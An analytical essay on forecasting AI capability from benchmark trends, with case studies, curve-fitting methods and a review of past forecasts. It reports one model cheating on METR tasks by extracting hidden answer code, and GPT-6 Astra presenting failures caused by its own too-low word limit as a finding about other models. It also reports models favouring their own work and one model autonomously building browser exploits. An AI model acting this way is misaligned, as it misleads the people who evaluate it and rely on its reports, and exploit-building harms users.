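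Anyone who extended the trend in scores from 2006 to 2016 would have predicted about 40 for both 2018 and 2020. Assuming that the gain from 2016 to 2018 would repeat would have given nearly 80 for 2020, much closer to the true result. But that forecast rests on a single interval, and a sceptic in 2018 could reasonably have expected the gain not to recur.

The leading groups then had little room left to improve on single proteins. From 2022 the organisers put more weight on complexes of several proteins, on RNA and on how small molecules bind to proteins. DeepMind didn't enter in 2022, but many of the leading groups built on its published software.

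### Image classification

The ImageNet contest ran from 2010 to 2017. Entrants trained software on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, then classified test photographs whose labels the organisers kept secret. The software's answer for a photograph counted as wrong if the correct category was not among its five best guesses.

| Year | Best error rate |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
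| 2012 | 15.3% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.6% |
| 2016 | 3.0% |
| 2017 | 2.3% |

The 2012 ImageNet winner, AlexNet, used a deep convolutional network trained on graphics processors, while the runner-up used older methods and had an error rate of 26.2%. The contest's large training set helped make AlexNet possible. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) notes that ImageNet had 100 times as many images as the most popular earlier benchmarks. Other groups adopted deep networks within a year, and error rates halved about every 1.8 years from 2012 to 2017.

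Secret labels did not stop people from tuning their software to the ImageNet test. In 2015 the organisers barred Baidu for a year because its team had used several accounts to exceed the limit on submissions. Each extra score gave the team a little more information about the labels.

By 2015 the best software in the ImageNet contest made fewer errors than a trained person, whose error rate on a sample of the images was 5.1%. The contest ended in 2017, and the record covers more than ten years only because researchers kept reporting scores on the photographs with public labels. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs by the original procedure and found that accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on them. Models that did better on the old photographs generally did better on the new ones too, so the old scores were a good guide to which model was better, even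 though they overstated how often it would be right on new photographs.

No single contest took ImageNet's place. Researchers moved on to locating and outlining objects, and later to models that answer questions about pictures.

### Detecting fake biometrics

A thief can hold up a photograph of someone's face, print an image of an eye or mould a fake fingerprint. The LivDet contests have tested software for detecting such fakes since 2009. The organisers reported these error rates for the winners of three iris contests:

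| Year | Fakes accepted | Real eyes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5.5% | 1.7% |
| 2017 | 14.7% | 3.4% |
| 2020 | 59.1% | 0.5% |

In 2020 the organisers added unfamiliar fakes and supplied no official training images. The winner also rejected fewer real eyes, which usually means letting more fakes through. The tenfold worse result therefore does not mean that the software became ten times worse in five years. Measuring progress in the software alone would require running the 2015 winners on the 2020 fakes, much as NIST compared old and new face software on the same photographs.

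Schuckers concluded in June 2026 that the algorithms were improving but that spoof detection was "still not a solved problem". Attackers now also use deepfakes, which they can show to a camera or feed directly into the system. Spoof detection therefore shows that a long test series does not always end with nearly perfect scores. It is weaker evidence that technical progress was slow, because the attacks kept changing. But a bank faces the latest attacks rather than those of 2015, so the rising error rates may matter more to it than progress on a fixed test.

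### How the series compare

| Series | Hidden from entrants | Slow period | Fast period | Main cause of the jump | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Photographs | 2010–2014 | 2014–2018 in searches | Deep networks, more data | Harder photographs, stricter thresholds |
| Speech | Transcripts, until each round ended | 2005–2007, meetings | 2011–2017, telephone calls | Deep networks, more data | Noisier recordings, public leaderboards |
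| Fingerprints | Prints | Unclear | No measured jump | – | Search test resumed in 2025 |
| Irises | Images | Unclear | No measured jump | – | Testing continued |
| CASP | Unpublished structures | 2006–2016, hardest proteins | 2016–2020 | Deep networks, known structures | Complexes, RNA, small molecules |
| ImageNet | Test labels | 2010–2011 | 2012–2017 | Deep networks, large training set | Other visual tasks |
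| Spoof detection | Test samples, some types of fake | No steady trend | No measured jump | – | New kinds of attack |

Face recognition is typical of the test series that deep networks transformed. But all four jumps came from the spread of one method, so they should not be counted as independent evidence that sudden progress is common. They are better evidence of how long a breakthrough takes to reach other fields. Deep networks produced large gains in speech recognition by 2011 and in image classification in 2012, but NIST first measured their full effect on mugshot searches in 2018, the year of AlphaFold's first win.

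### Which series people remember

Sudden progress is probably more common among famous test series than among test series in general. Suppose 20 of 100 long-running series had a sudden jump, and people still discuss 80% of those but only 10% of the rest. They would discuss 16 series with a jump and eight without, so two-thirds of the familiar examples would show sudden progress, even though only a fifth of all series did.

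Funding can have a similar effect. According to Woodland's slides, DARPA would continue its speech programme only if the teams met their error targets. If a funder stops testing when progress is slow, the record will contain few long plateaus. Raji and colleagues also describe how AI researchers concentrate on a few influential benchmarks, which leaves less attention for tasks where scores hardly move.

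One remedy is to choose a testing agency first and then count all its series, including the forgotten ones. Two of the four NIST technologies compared here had a clear jump. Four technologies are too few and too closely related to give a reliable frequency, and gaps in the fingerprint record could conceal a jump. Nobody appears to have made a proper count, which would also include the tests that NIST abandoned.

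## How frontier AI benchmark scores are extrapolated

Benchmarks for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, usually report successes rather than misses. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so extending a straight line through rising scores eventually predicts an impossible score. To avoid this, forecasters mainly fit an S-shaped curve to a single benchmark, combine many benchmarks into an index with no upper limit, or convert scores into the length of task that a model can complete.

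### An S-shaped curve for one benchmark

The usual S-shaped curve is the logistic function,

S(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where S is the score at time t, L is the ceiling, t₀ is the date when the score reaches half the ceiling, and k sets the steepness. If the ceiling is 100%, the odds of success, S/(1 − S), grow by the same factor in every month. Near the top, misses shrink exponentially with a halving time of ln 2/k, so the curve ends up following the same rule as the face recognition trends.

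The early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that small differences in early data can produce very different estimated ceilings, so it doesn't fit a logistic curve to its own trend over time.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI keeps unpublished, shows how serious this is. The best score rose from about 5% at the test's launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The scores in between come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and two articles in The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* and *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The dates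 in the table are release dates, except those for the test's launch and the final result.

| Date | Model | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | Original | about 5% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 19% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Revised | about 75% |
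| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Revised | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Revised | 97.6% |

Suppose someone had fitted a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% in October 2025. GPT-5 Pro had solved six of 48 problems, or 12.5%. The odds of success had risen from 0.05/0.95 to 0.125/0.875 in three months, so

k = [ln(0.125/0.875) − ln(0.05/0.95)] / 3 ≈ 0.33 per month.

At that pace, the best score would reach 97.6% in March 2027, about 20 months after the launch and six months later than it actually did. Changing the counts by just a problem or two shifts the projected date greatly, as the next table shows.

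| Score in July 2025 | Score in October 2025 | Monthly growth in odds | Reaches 50% | Reaches 97.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 of 48 | 1.4 times | April 2026 | March 2027 |
| 2 of 48 | 8 of 48 | 1.7 times | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| 3 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 1.2 times | September 2026 | May 2028 |

Errors of this size are realistic. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of Epoch AI's two runs, but eight different problems across both. Epoch AI later discovered that its grader had rejected a correct answer from GPT-5 Pro and several other models, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. These calculations also assume that the ceiling, L, is known. Two points aren't enough to estimate L as well, because for any ceiling above 12.5%, some curve passes through both.

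Adding two more results made the forecast much more accurate. A least-squares fit to the four scores up to December 2025 predicts a score of 97.6% in late November 2026, about two months too late.

That success was partly luck, because the test changed in the meantime. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the June 2026 revision corrected 12 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems and removed seven. If nobody could have earned credit on those 19, the maximum score on the original set was about 62%. A curve with a ceiling of 100% would have been a bad forecast of scores on the original test. It was nearly right because Epoch AI repaired the test before scores reached that lower limit.

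### An index over many benchmarks

A benchmark's trend line cannot continue once models score near the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks on one scale. According to Epoch AI, the index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four benchmark scores for each model.

The method comes from item response theory, which designers of school examinations use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its simplest useful form, the predicted success rate is

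p = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply the test separates weaker from stronger models. The curve is logistic again, but with ability on the horizontal axis instead of time. Models that have taken both an easy test and a hard one tie the two together, so a new benchmark can extend the scale upwards after an old one has filled up.

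On a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, models with abilities of 140, 150 and 160 would score 27%, 50% and 73%. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

In data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out. The frontier for non-reasoning models rose by only 6 points a year.

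That change of pace would have caused a large forecasting error. Continuing the trend for non-reasoning models from February 2025 gives about 144 points for June 2026, nearly 19 points below Claude Fable 5's score. The error is almost as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A forecaster at the time could already see that reasoning models were doing better, but had only a few months of data on how fast they were improving.

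Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight types of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on later models, then added one more observation and repeated. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. On the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning tasks that allows five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best.

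The three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, so developers can easily train models on such tasks. An index reflects imbalances like this in the benchmarks it combines. Raji and colleagues argued in 2021 that supposedly general benchmarks are collections of whatever tasks were easy to obtain, rather than a systematic sample of an ability. Averaging over three dozen of them reduces the noise from any single test, but the average still omits the kinds of work that none of them covers.

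Epoch AI also publishes its trend as a dated forecast, which makes it checkable. It predicted that a record-setting model on 19 November 2026 would score 168.3 points, with a 90% interval of 164.7 to 174.4. Early results were slightly below the trend, which had reached 164.5 by mid-August. No model had by then beaten Claude Fable 5's score from June, and the closest, Claude Opus 5, had 161.6. Two months without a record is well within the normal spacing of releases, so this isn't yet evidence of a slowdown.

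### The length of tasks a model can complete

METR's time horizon has units that people can understand. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks that took from a second to 30 hours, and then had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model they fitted

p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the time a person needs for the task and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the success rate is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

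For example, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of 0.59 with natural logarithms. The fitted curve gives it a one-in-three chance of completing a task that would take a person a 40-hour week. The success rate falls so gradually with task length that a model with a 12-hour horizon can fail some one-hour tasks and complete some week-long ones.

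Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% intervals for the 50% horizon:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
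| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

METR estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019. For models since 2023, METR's current estimate of the doubling time is 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158.

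Forecasters often ask when the horizon will reach 167 hours, a working month. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that this would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of 17.4 hours is 3.3 doublings short of a month, and at 129 days per doubling, the horizon would reach a month in June 2027. Using the optimistic ends of the intervals for both the horizon and the doubling time gives September 2026, and using the pessimistic ends gives February 2028. Combining extremes exaggerates the uncertainty somewhat, but the calculation also assumes that the trend continues, and neither interval accounts for the possibility that it won't.

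By late 2026 METR could no longer measure frontier models well. The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The last update in its log dates from May 2026, so nobody can use this series to check whether models from the following autumn stayed on the trend.

Equal steps on METR's chart may also not reflect equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that two-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI models as 30-minute tasks, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. A model whose horizon went from three minutes to 30 had therefore improved much less than one that went from 30 minutes to five hours, though both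 gains are tenfold.

Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's on all 12 of their measures, mostly because of models with horizons between two and 15 minutes. They don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted the models' underlying abilities instead of their horizons, the result was almost identical to METR's original chart. But they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate on tasks longer than the current ones. If difficulty levels off again over some range of task lengths, horizons will rise sharply across that range without much change in ability.

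### How earlier forecasts fared

In 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran a contest to forecast the best scores on several benchmarks. Two of them tested language models: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the forecasts with the results after a year. Forecasters had predicted 12.7% on MATH for June 2022, but the best model scored 50.3%, close to the roughly 52% they had predicted for 2025. On MMLU they had predicted 57.1%, and the best model scored 67.5%. Progress was slower than expected on one of the other benchmarks, which tested how well image classifiers resist deliberate attacks.

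A larger tournament in 2022 collected forecasts from both specialists and superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier contests. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) checked these forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. On four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. The specialists' median date for an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. Systems reached that standard in July 2025. Knowledge of the field evidently helped, but the specialists still underestimated the pace of progress.

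One recent extrapolation was also too cautious. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), researchers measured the length of task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that this horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028. Within months, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was roughly 15 to 40 minutes, though the estimate is imprecise because the model solved so much of their test.

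METR's original trend is a fairer check because the rule was public and anyone can apply it. METR's revised measurements give OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, a horizon of 121 minutes. If that horizon doubled every 207 days, as in the original trend, it would reach about 6.8 hours by April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was 17.4 hours, about two and a half times the projection, and the bottom of its interval, 8.5 hours, was also higher. Kwa and colleagues had noted that o3 was already above their line and that progress might have sped up.

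*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) erred in the other direction. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, would be 87% at the start of 2026. The best widely reported score was 80.9%, from Claude Opus 4.5.

| Quantity forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
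| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2030 (specialists), 2035 (superforecasters) | 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified, start of 2026 | 87% | 80.9% |
| METR's 50% horizon, April 2026 | 6.8 hours | 17.4 hours |
| Horizon without written reasoning | 7 minutes by 2028 | about 15–40 minutes in 2026 |

Most of the wrong forecasts predicted too little progress, and the underestimates were much larger than the one overestimate. However, the list isn't a random sample, and several of its forecasts failed for the same reason: they assumed that progress would continue at its pace from before reasoning models. The face recognition forecasts were also too low four times in a row before the fifth was far too high.

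Tests on held-out models measure forecast errors more systematically. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, David Owen (2024) predicted the scores of larger models from those of smaller ones. When he extrapolated over a tenfold increase in training computation, his forecasts were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the mean score on a group of difficult tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks. This supports using an index rather than a single benchmark. But Owen's method requires knowing how much computation went into each model, which the leading companies now rarely disclose.

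### Leaked, faulty and changing tests

A model may have seen test questions and answers in its training data, which is known as contamination. If a share c of the questions has leaked and the model gets all of those right, then

reported score = c + (1 − c) × p,

where p is its success rate on questions it hasn't seen. With 20% of questions leaked, a model that can solve 60% of new ones scores 68%. Leaks that spread over time therefore make progress look too fast. Faulty questions work in the opposite direction, like the wrong labels in NIST's mugshot test. A model that can solve 90% of valid questions scores only 63% when 30% of the questions reject correct answers.

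SWE-bench Verified had both problems. Its tasks come from public software projects, so their solutions were online for any developer to collect. In February 2026, OpenAI declared that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the tasks in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The forecast of 87% may therefore have overestimated how much scores on the benchmark could still rise more than it overestimated the models' ability.

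Keeping questions private prevents most leaks, but OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems and their solutions. GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 over two runs: five of the 20 problems OpenAI couldn't see (25%) and three of the 28 it could (11%). This suggests that access didn't raise GPT-5 Pro's score, though the numbers are tiny. Claude Fable 5's 88% is stronger evidence that access doesn't explain the later scores, since Anthropic didn't fund the test.

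Keeping the questions private did not improve them, and it kept outsiders from finding the mistakes. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After human review, Epoch AI put the share with errors at 42%. Mathematicians had vetted every problem, but the errors were discovered only when models were good enough to help find them.

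Scores also depend on the model's tools, its budget and the software around it. GPT-5 Pro's score on Tier 4 rises from 13% to 17% if success on either of two attempts counts. When METR changed its testing system, its time-horizon estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Those differences are within the margins of error, but a forecaster who mixes results from several set-ups adds such shifts to the trend.

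Revising a test can change the measured trend. METR (2026) introduced the current task set, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR considers the new set better but acknowledges that it measures a slightly different quantity. People had been timed completing only five of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more, so the lengths of the rest are estimates.

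How the scorer treats cheating can matter more than any of this. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours |
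| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to more than a year and a half of progress at a doubling time of 129 days. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

### The August 2026 audit

Fabricio Costa set out to forecast milestones in AI capability but concluded that the public data couldn't support his planned analysis. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), he audited the evidence available on 12 August 2026 for 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions.

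A natural way to forecast capability is to relate it to the computation used in training, then project how much computation future models will use. Costa found an estimate of training computation for 43 of the 62 systems and a METR time horizon for 26, but both for only seven. All 35 systems with openly published weights had a computation estimate, but none had a time horizon. Among the 27 closed systems, 19 had no computation estimate, including every one released in 2026. A forecaster would therefore learn little about the newest models, which matter most, from a curve fitted to the seven systems with both.

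Costa also checked whether results from successive versions of a test can form one series. For seven models that METR had measured on both its old and new tasks, each doubling of the time horizon on the old tasks corresponded to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new ones. Joining the two sets of results without a correction would make progress appear to speed up at the join. Seven models are too few to estimate the correction precisely. Costa estimated that detecting a 10% difference in slope between two versions of a test would take roughly 23 to 31 models measured on both.

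Many of the 71 quantitative results were also not independent of one another, because METR produced 52 of them (73%) using one set of tasks. Any faults in those tasks affect all 52 results, so a narrow error band around their trend can be misleading. Costa calculated that the results were as concentrated as if they had come in equal shares from fewer than two sources.

Some of that concentration comes from his choices, since he selected systems partly for an analysis based on METR's horizons. He describes the 62 as an audit sample rather than a census. A sample built around the ECI would have had a different main source. The missing computation figures are harder to attribute to his selection, because they depend on what companies disclose.

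Costa doesn't conclude that forecasting is impossible, but he asks anyone who publishes a dated forecast to state exactly what it predicts, which version of the test it uses, how that version connects to earlier ones, and which tools and budget the model had. They should also report how many systems support the claimed relationship, how independent the sources are, and how the method performs on past data under rules fixed beforehand. By that standard, anyone publishing a Tier 4 forecast in October 2025 would have had to disclose that it rested on a handful of solved problems, from one organisation, on a test that nobody outside could check for errors.

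## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI

Forecasters of frontier AI have only a few years of results to learn from, which makes the much longer record of face recognition attractive. The case for borrowing from it is an argument from analogy:

1. Face recognition progress changed pace without any warning in its own error curve.
2. Its tests stopped showing gains at different times.
3. Lower average error did not bring equal gains for every group.
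4. Gains on tests reached users late, and only in part.
5. Frontier models resemble face recognition in the respects that produced these four results.

If all five premises hold, forecasters should expect the same four things of frontier AI. The first four premises are claims about the past, and the evidence for them is fairly good. The argument depends most on the fifth, because two records can look alike by coincidence. The fifth premise holds only where the cause of a result in face recognition also operates in frontier AI.

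### Changes of pace

Misses in NIST's mugshot searches fell by a fifth between 2010 and 2014, then by a factor of twenty between 2014 and 2018. The faster improvement was arguably foreseeable from neural network research, but not from the error curve, and people who extrapolate usually look only at the curve.

A more serious objection is that the jumps in face recognition, speech, protein structure and image classification all came from deep networks, so they amount to one event. But another has since occurred in frontier AI, where the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began to rise more than twice as fast once developers introduced reasoning models in late 2024. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the computing capacity the world adds each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. Anyone forecasting from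 hardware growth would therefore have expected progress to slow.

Epoch AI's forecast for 19 November 2026 gives early evidence on whether forecast intervals are wide enough to include surprises. The central forecast was 168.3 points, with a 90% interval of 164.7 to 174.4. Claude Fable 5.2 came out ten days before that date and scored 174, just inside the top of the interval. The central forecast was therefore 5.7 points too low, or about five months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

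Part of that surprise may come from a shift in the ECI scale. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gave GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166, but by late October *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave it 169. If all the top scores rose by three points for reasons unrelated to the models, Fable 5.2 was only a little over two months ahead of the forecast. Bogaart and colleagues also caution that Fable 5.2 is a single data point.

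### Tests that fill up at different times

NIST's mugshot scores levelled off while errors on turned faces were still falling. Wrong labels probably explain some of the levelling off, but a forecaster who has only test scores can't separate faults in the test from limits of the technology. Frontier AI benchmarks have faults too. In October 2026 Epoch AI reviewed eight of them, grading one as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

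Performance can be extremely uneven where the tests are sound. Mantell and Stewart describe a benchmark based on Slay the Spire, a deck-building strategy video game. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of runs at that difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%. Depending on which difficulty is charted, the models would appear either to have solved the game or to have barely started.

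The ranking of the leading models also changes with the subject. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra had a record score of 170 in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Mollick (2026) used Fable 5.2 before its release and, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged it close to expert level at most intellectual work on a computer but still well behind people in parts of many tasks. He wrote that the weak spots are harder to describe than before because they are no longer simple errors. This is one experienced user's impression, but if he is right, test designers will find it harder to write questions that expose the remaining weaknesses.

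### Who shares in the gains

High accuracy in face recognition shrank the gaps between demographic groups in misses, but large gaps in false matches remained until developers worked on them directly. Some leading developers have now nearly closed their gaps. This record only partly supports the expectation that frontier models will close their own gaps between groups as they improve.

For a language model, it is also less clear which groups to compare. FAS points out that even for faces, nobody knows whether race, skin tone or facial structure is the best way to divide people. It adds that gaps between groups may be larger in uncontrolled settings than benchmarks suggest. Users of a language model differ in language, dialect, expertise and the tasks they use it for, but the usual summary measures, the ECI and METR's time horizon, give each model a number without separating results by user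 group.

A model's average success rate can rise while the gap between groups of users widens. Suppose 90% of users write in English and 10% in a language with little training data. An upgrade raises the success rate for English users from 80% to 90% and leaves the rate for the others at 50%. The average rises from 77% to 86%, but the gap grows from 30 points to 40.

Unequal false match rates probably result from uneven training data. Language models are also trained on uneven data, because far more text exists in some languages than in others. This makes the resemblance plausible, but it has been measured much less than the other parts of the analogy, so a forecaster should treat equal gains as an open question.

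### From benchmark scores to finished work

Misaligned cameras and old gallery photographs don't affect frontier models, so their scores might carry over to real use more fully than those of face recognition software. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested this by giving six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about the same context as a new employee, and one attempt without human help.

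*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. A manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that require judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

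Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although their similar ECI scores suggested they would be about equally useful. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for anyone who plans to let a model check itself.

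If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's upgrade added 17 points to its score, and OpenAI's, which came within weeks of it, added none. Both rounds cover a handful of tasks at one demanding employer, and neither gave the models the feedback that a new employee would get. The results are better evidence of whether models can work alone than of whether they are useful.

An average of 82% can be further from usable work than it sounds. Suppose a piece of work has ten requirements, all of which it must meet, and a model meets each with probability q. If failures are independent, the chance that the whole piece is acceptable is q¹⁰:

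| Requirements met on average | Chance that all ten are met |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

In practice, failures tend to cluster in the same pieces of work, so the true chances at the low end are probably higher. Still, usefulness can stay low for a long time while the average climbs, then rise quickly near the top. Epoch AI has seen this with basic chart-making, which it dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work.

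### Code that passes and code that gets merged

Software offers a direct comparison between passing a test and producing something usable. METR (2026) found that maintainers, the people who decide whether to merge proposed changes into a software project, would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. If that held across the benchmark, a model with a score of 60% would produce a mergeable change about 30% of the time. METR does not regard this as a basic limit on the models, because they had no chance to revise their changes after comments, as a human developer could. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the rejection rate may have changed since.

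FrontierCode includes the maintainer's standard in its score. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented it in June for Cognition, a company that makes coding agents. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a model works alone on a real issue from an open-source project. Its change then has to pass hidden tests and meet criteria written by a maintainer, such as not breaking anything else and following the project's conventions.

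Cognition released version 2.0 of the benchmark in October 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Fable 5.2 a score of 49.1%, the highest in the company's comparison. The benchmark is closer to a scenario test than to a record of what maintainers merged. Its issues are hard, so the score doesn't mean that maintainers would reject half of the model's routine work. Epoch AI found too little public information to vouch for version 1.1.

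Other tests that imitate paid work give different impressions of how far models have come. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a best score of 75.5% on tasks in banking, law and consulting that take people several hours. In June 2026, HRD America's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* reported that scores on the Remote Labor Index, which grades whole freelance projects, were rising more slowly than scores on tests of separate skills.

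### Trials of productivity

A controlled trial can measure whether people finish work sooner with AI, which a benchmark can't. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

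METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, but both margins of error included zero. METR considered the figures unreliable because some developers stayed away or held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helps those people and tasks most, so the trial likely underestimated the benefit.

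Both trials predate the models of late 2026, so they are poor evidence about the size of today's gains. They are more useful as a warning that such gains are hard to measure. In the first trial, developers' own impressions were wrong by about 40 percentage points. By the second, the tools had become so popular that a fair comparison group was hard to find. Someone forecasting productivity in 2028 may have no reliable measurement to check the forecast against.

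### Where transfer has been fast

Some skills have gone from benchmark to finished work within months. Anthropic reports that during testing, Fable 5.2 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.2, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. It also reports that they translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, in 30 hours. A company picks its best examples, so these don't give a success rate, but specialists could not have delegated this kind of work to a model a year or two earlier. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also reports a growing role for AI in new mathematics papers.

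Harmful skills can improve just as fast. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline experiment in which GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, attacked six recent versions of the Firefox browser. The model used published security fixes that had not yet reached users to build web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer. It did this without human help, at a cost of about $1,000 per version. The researchers could not get the same result with Chrome.

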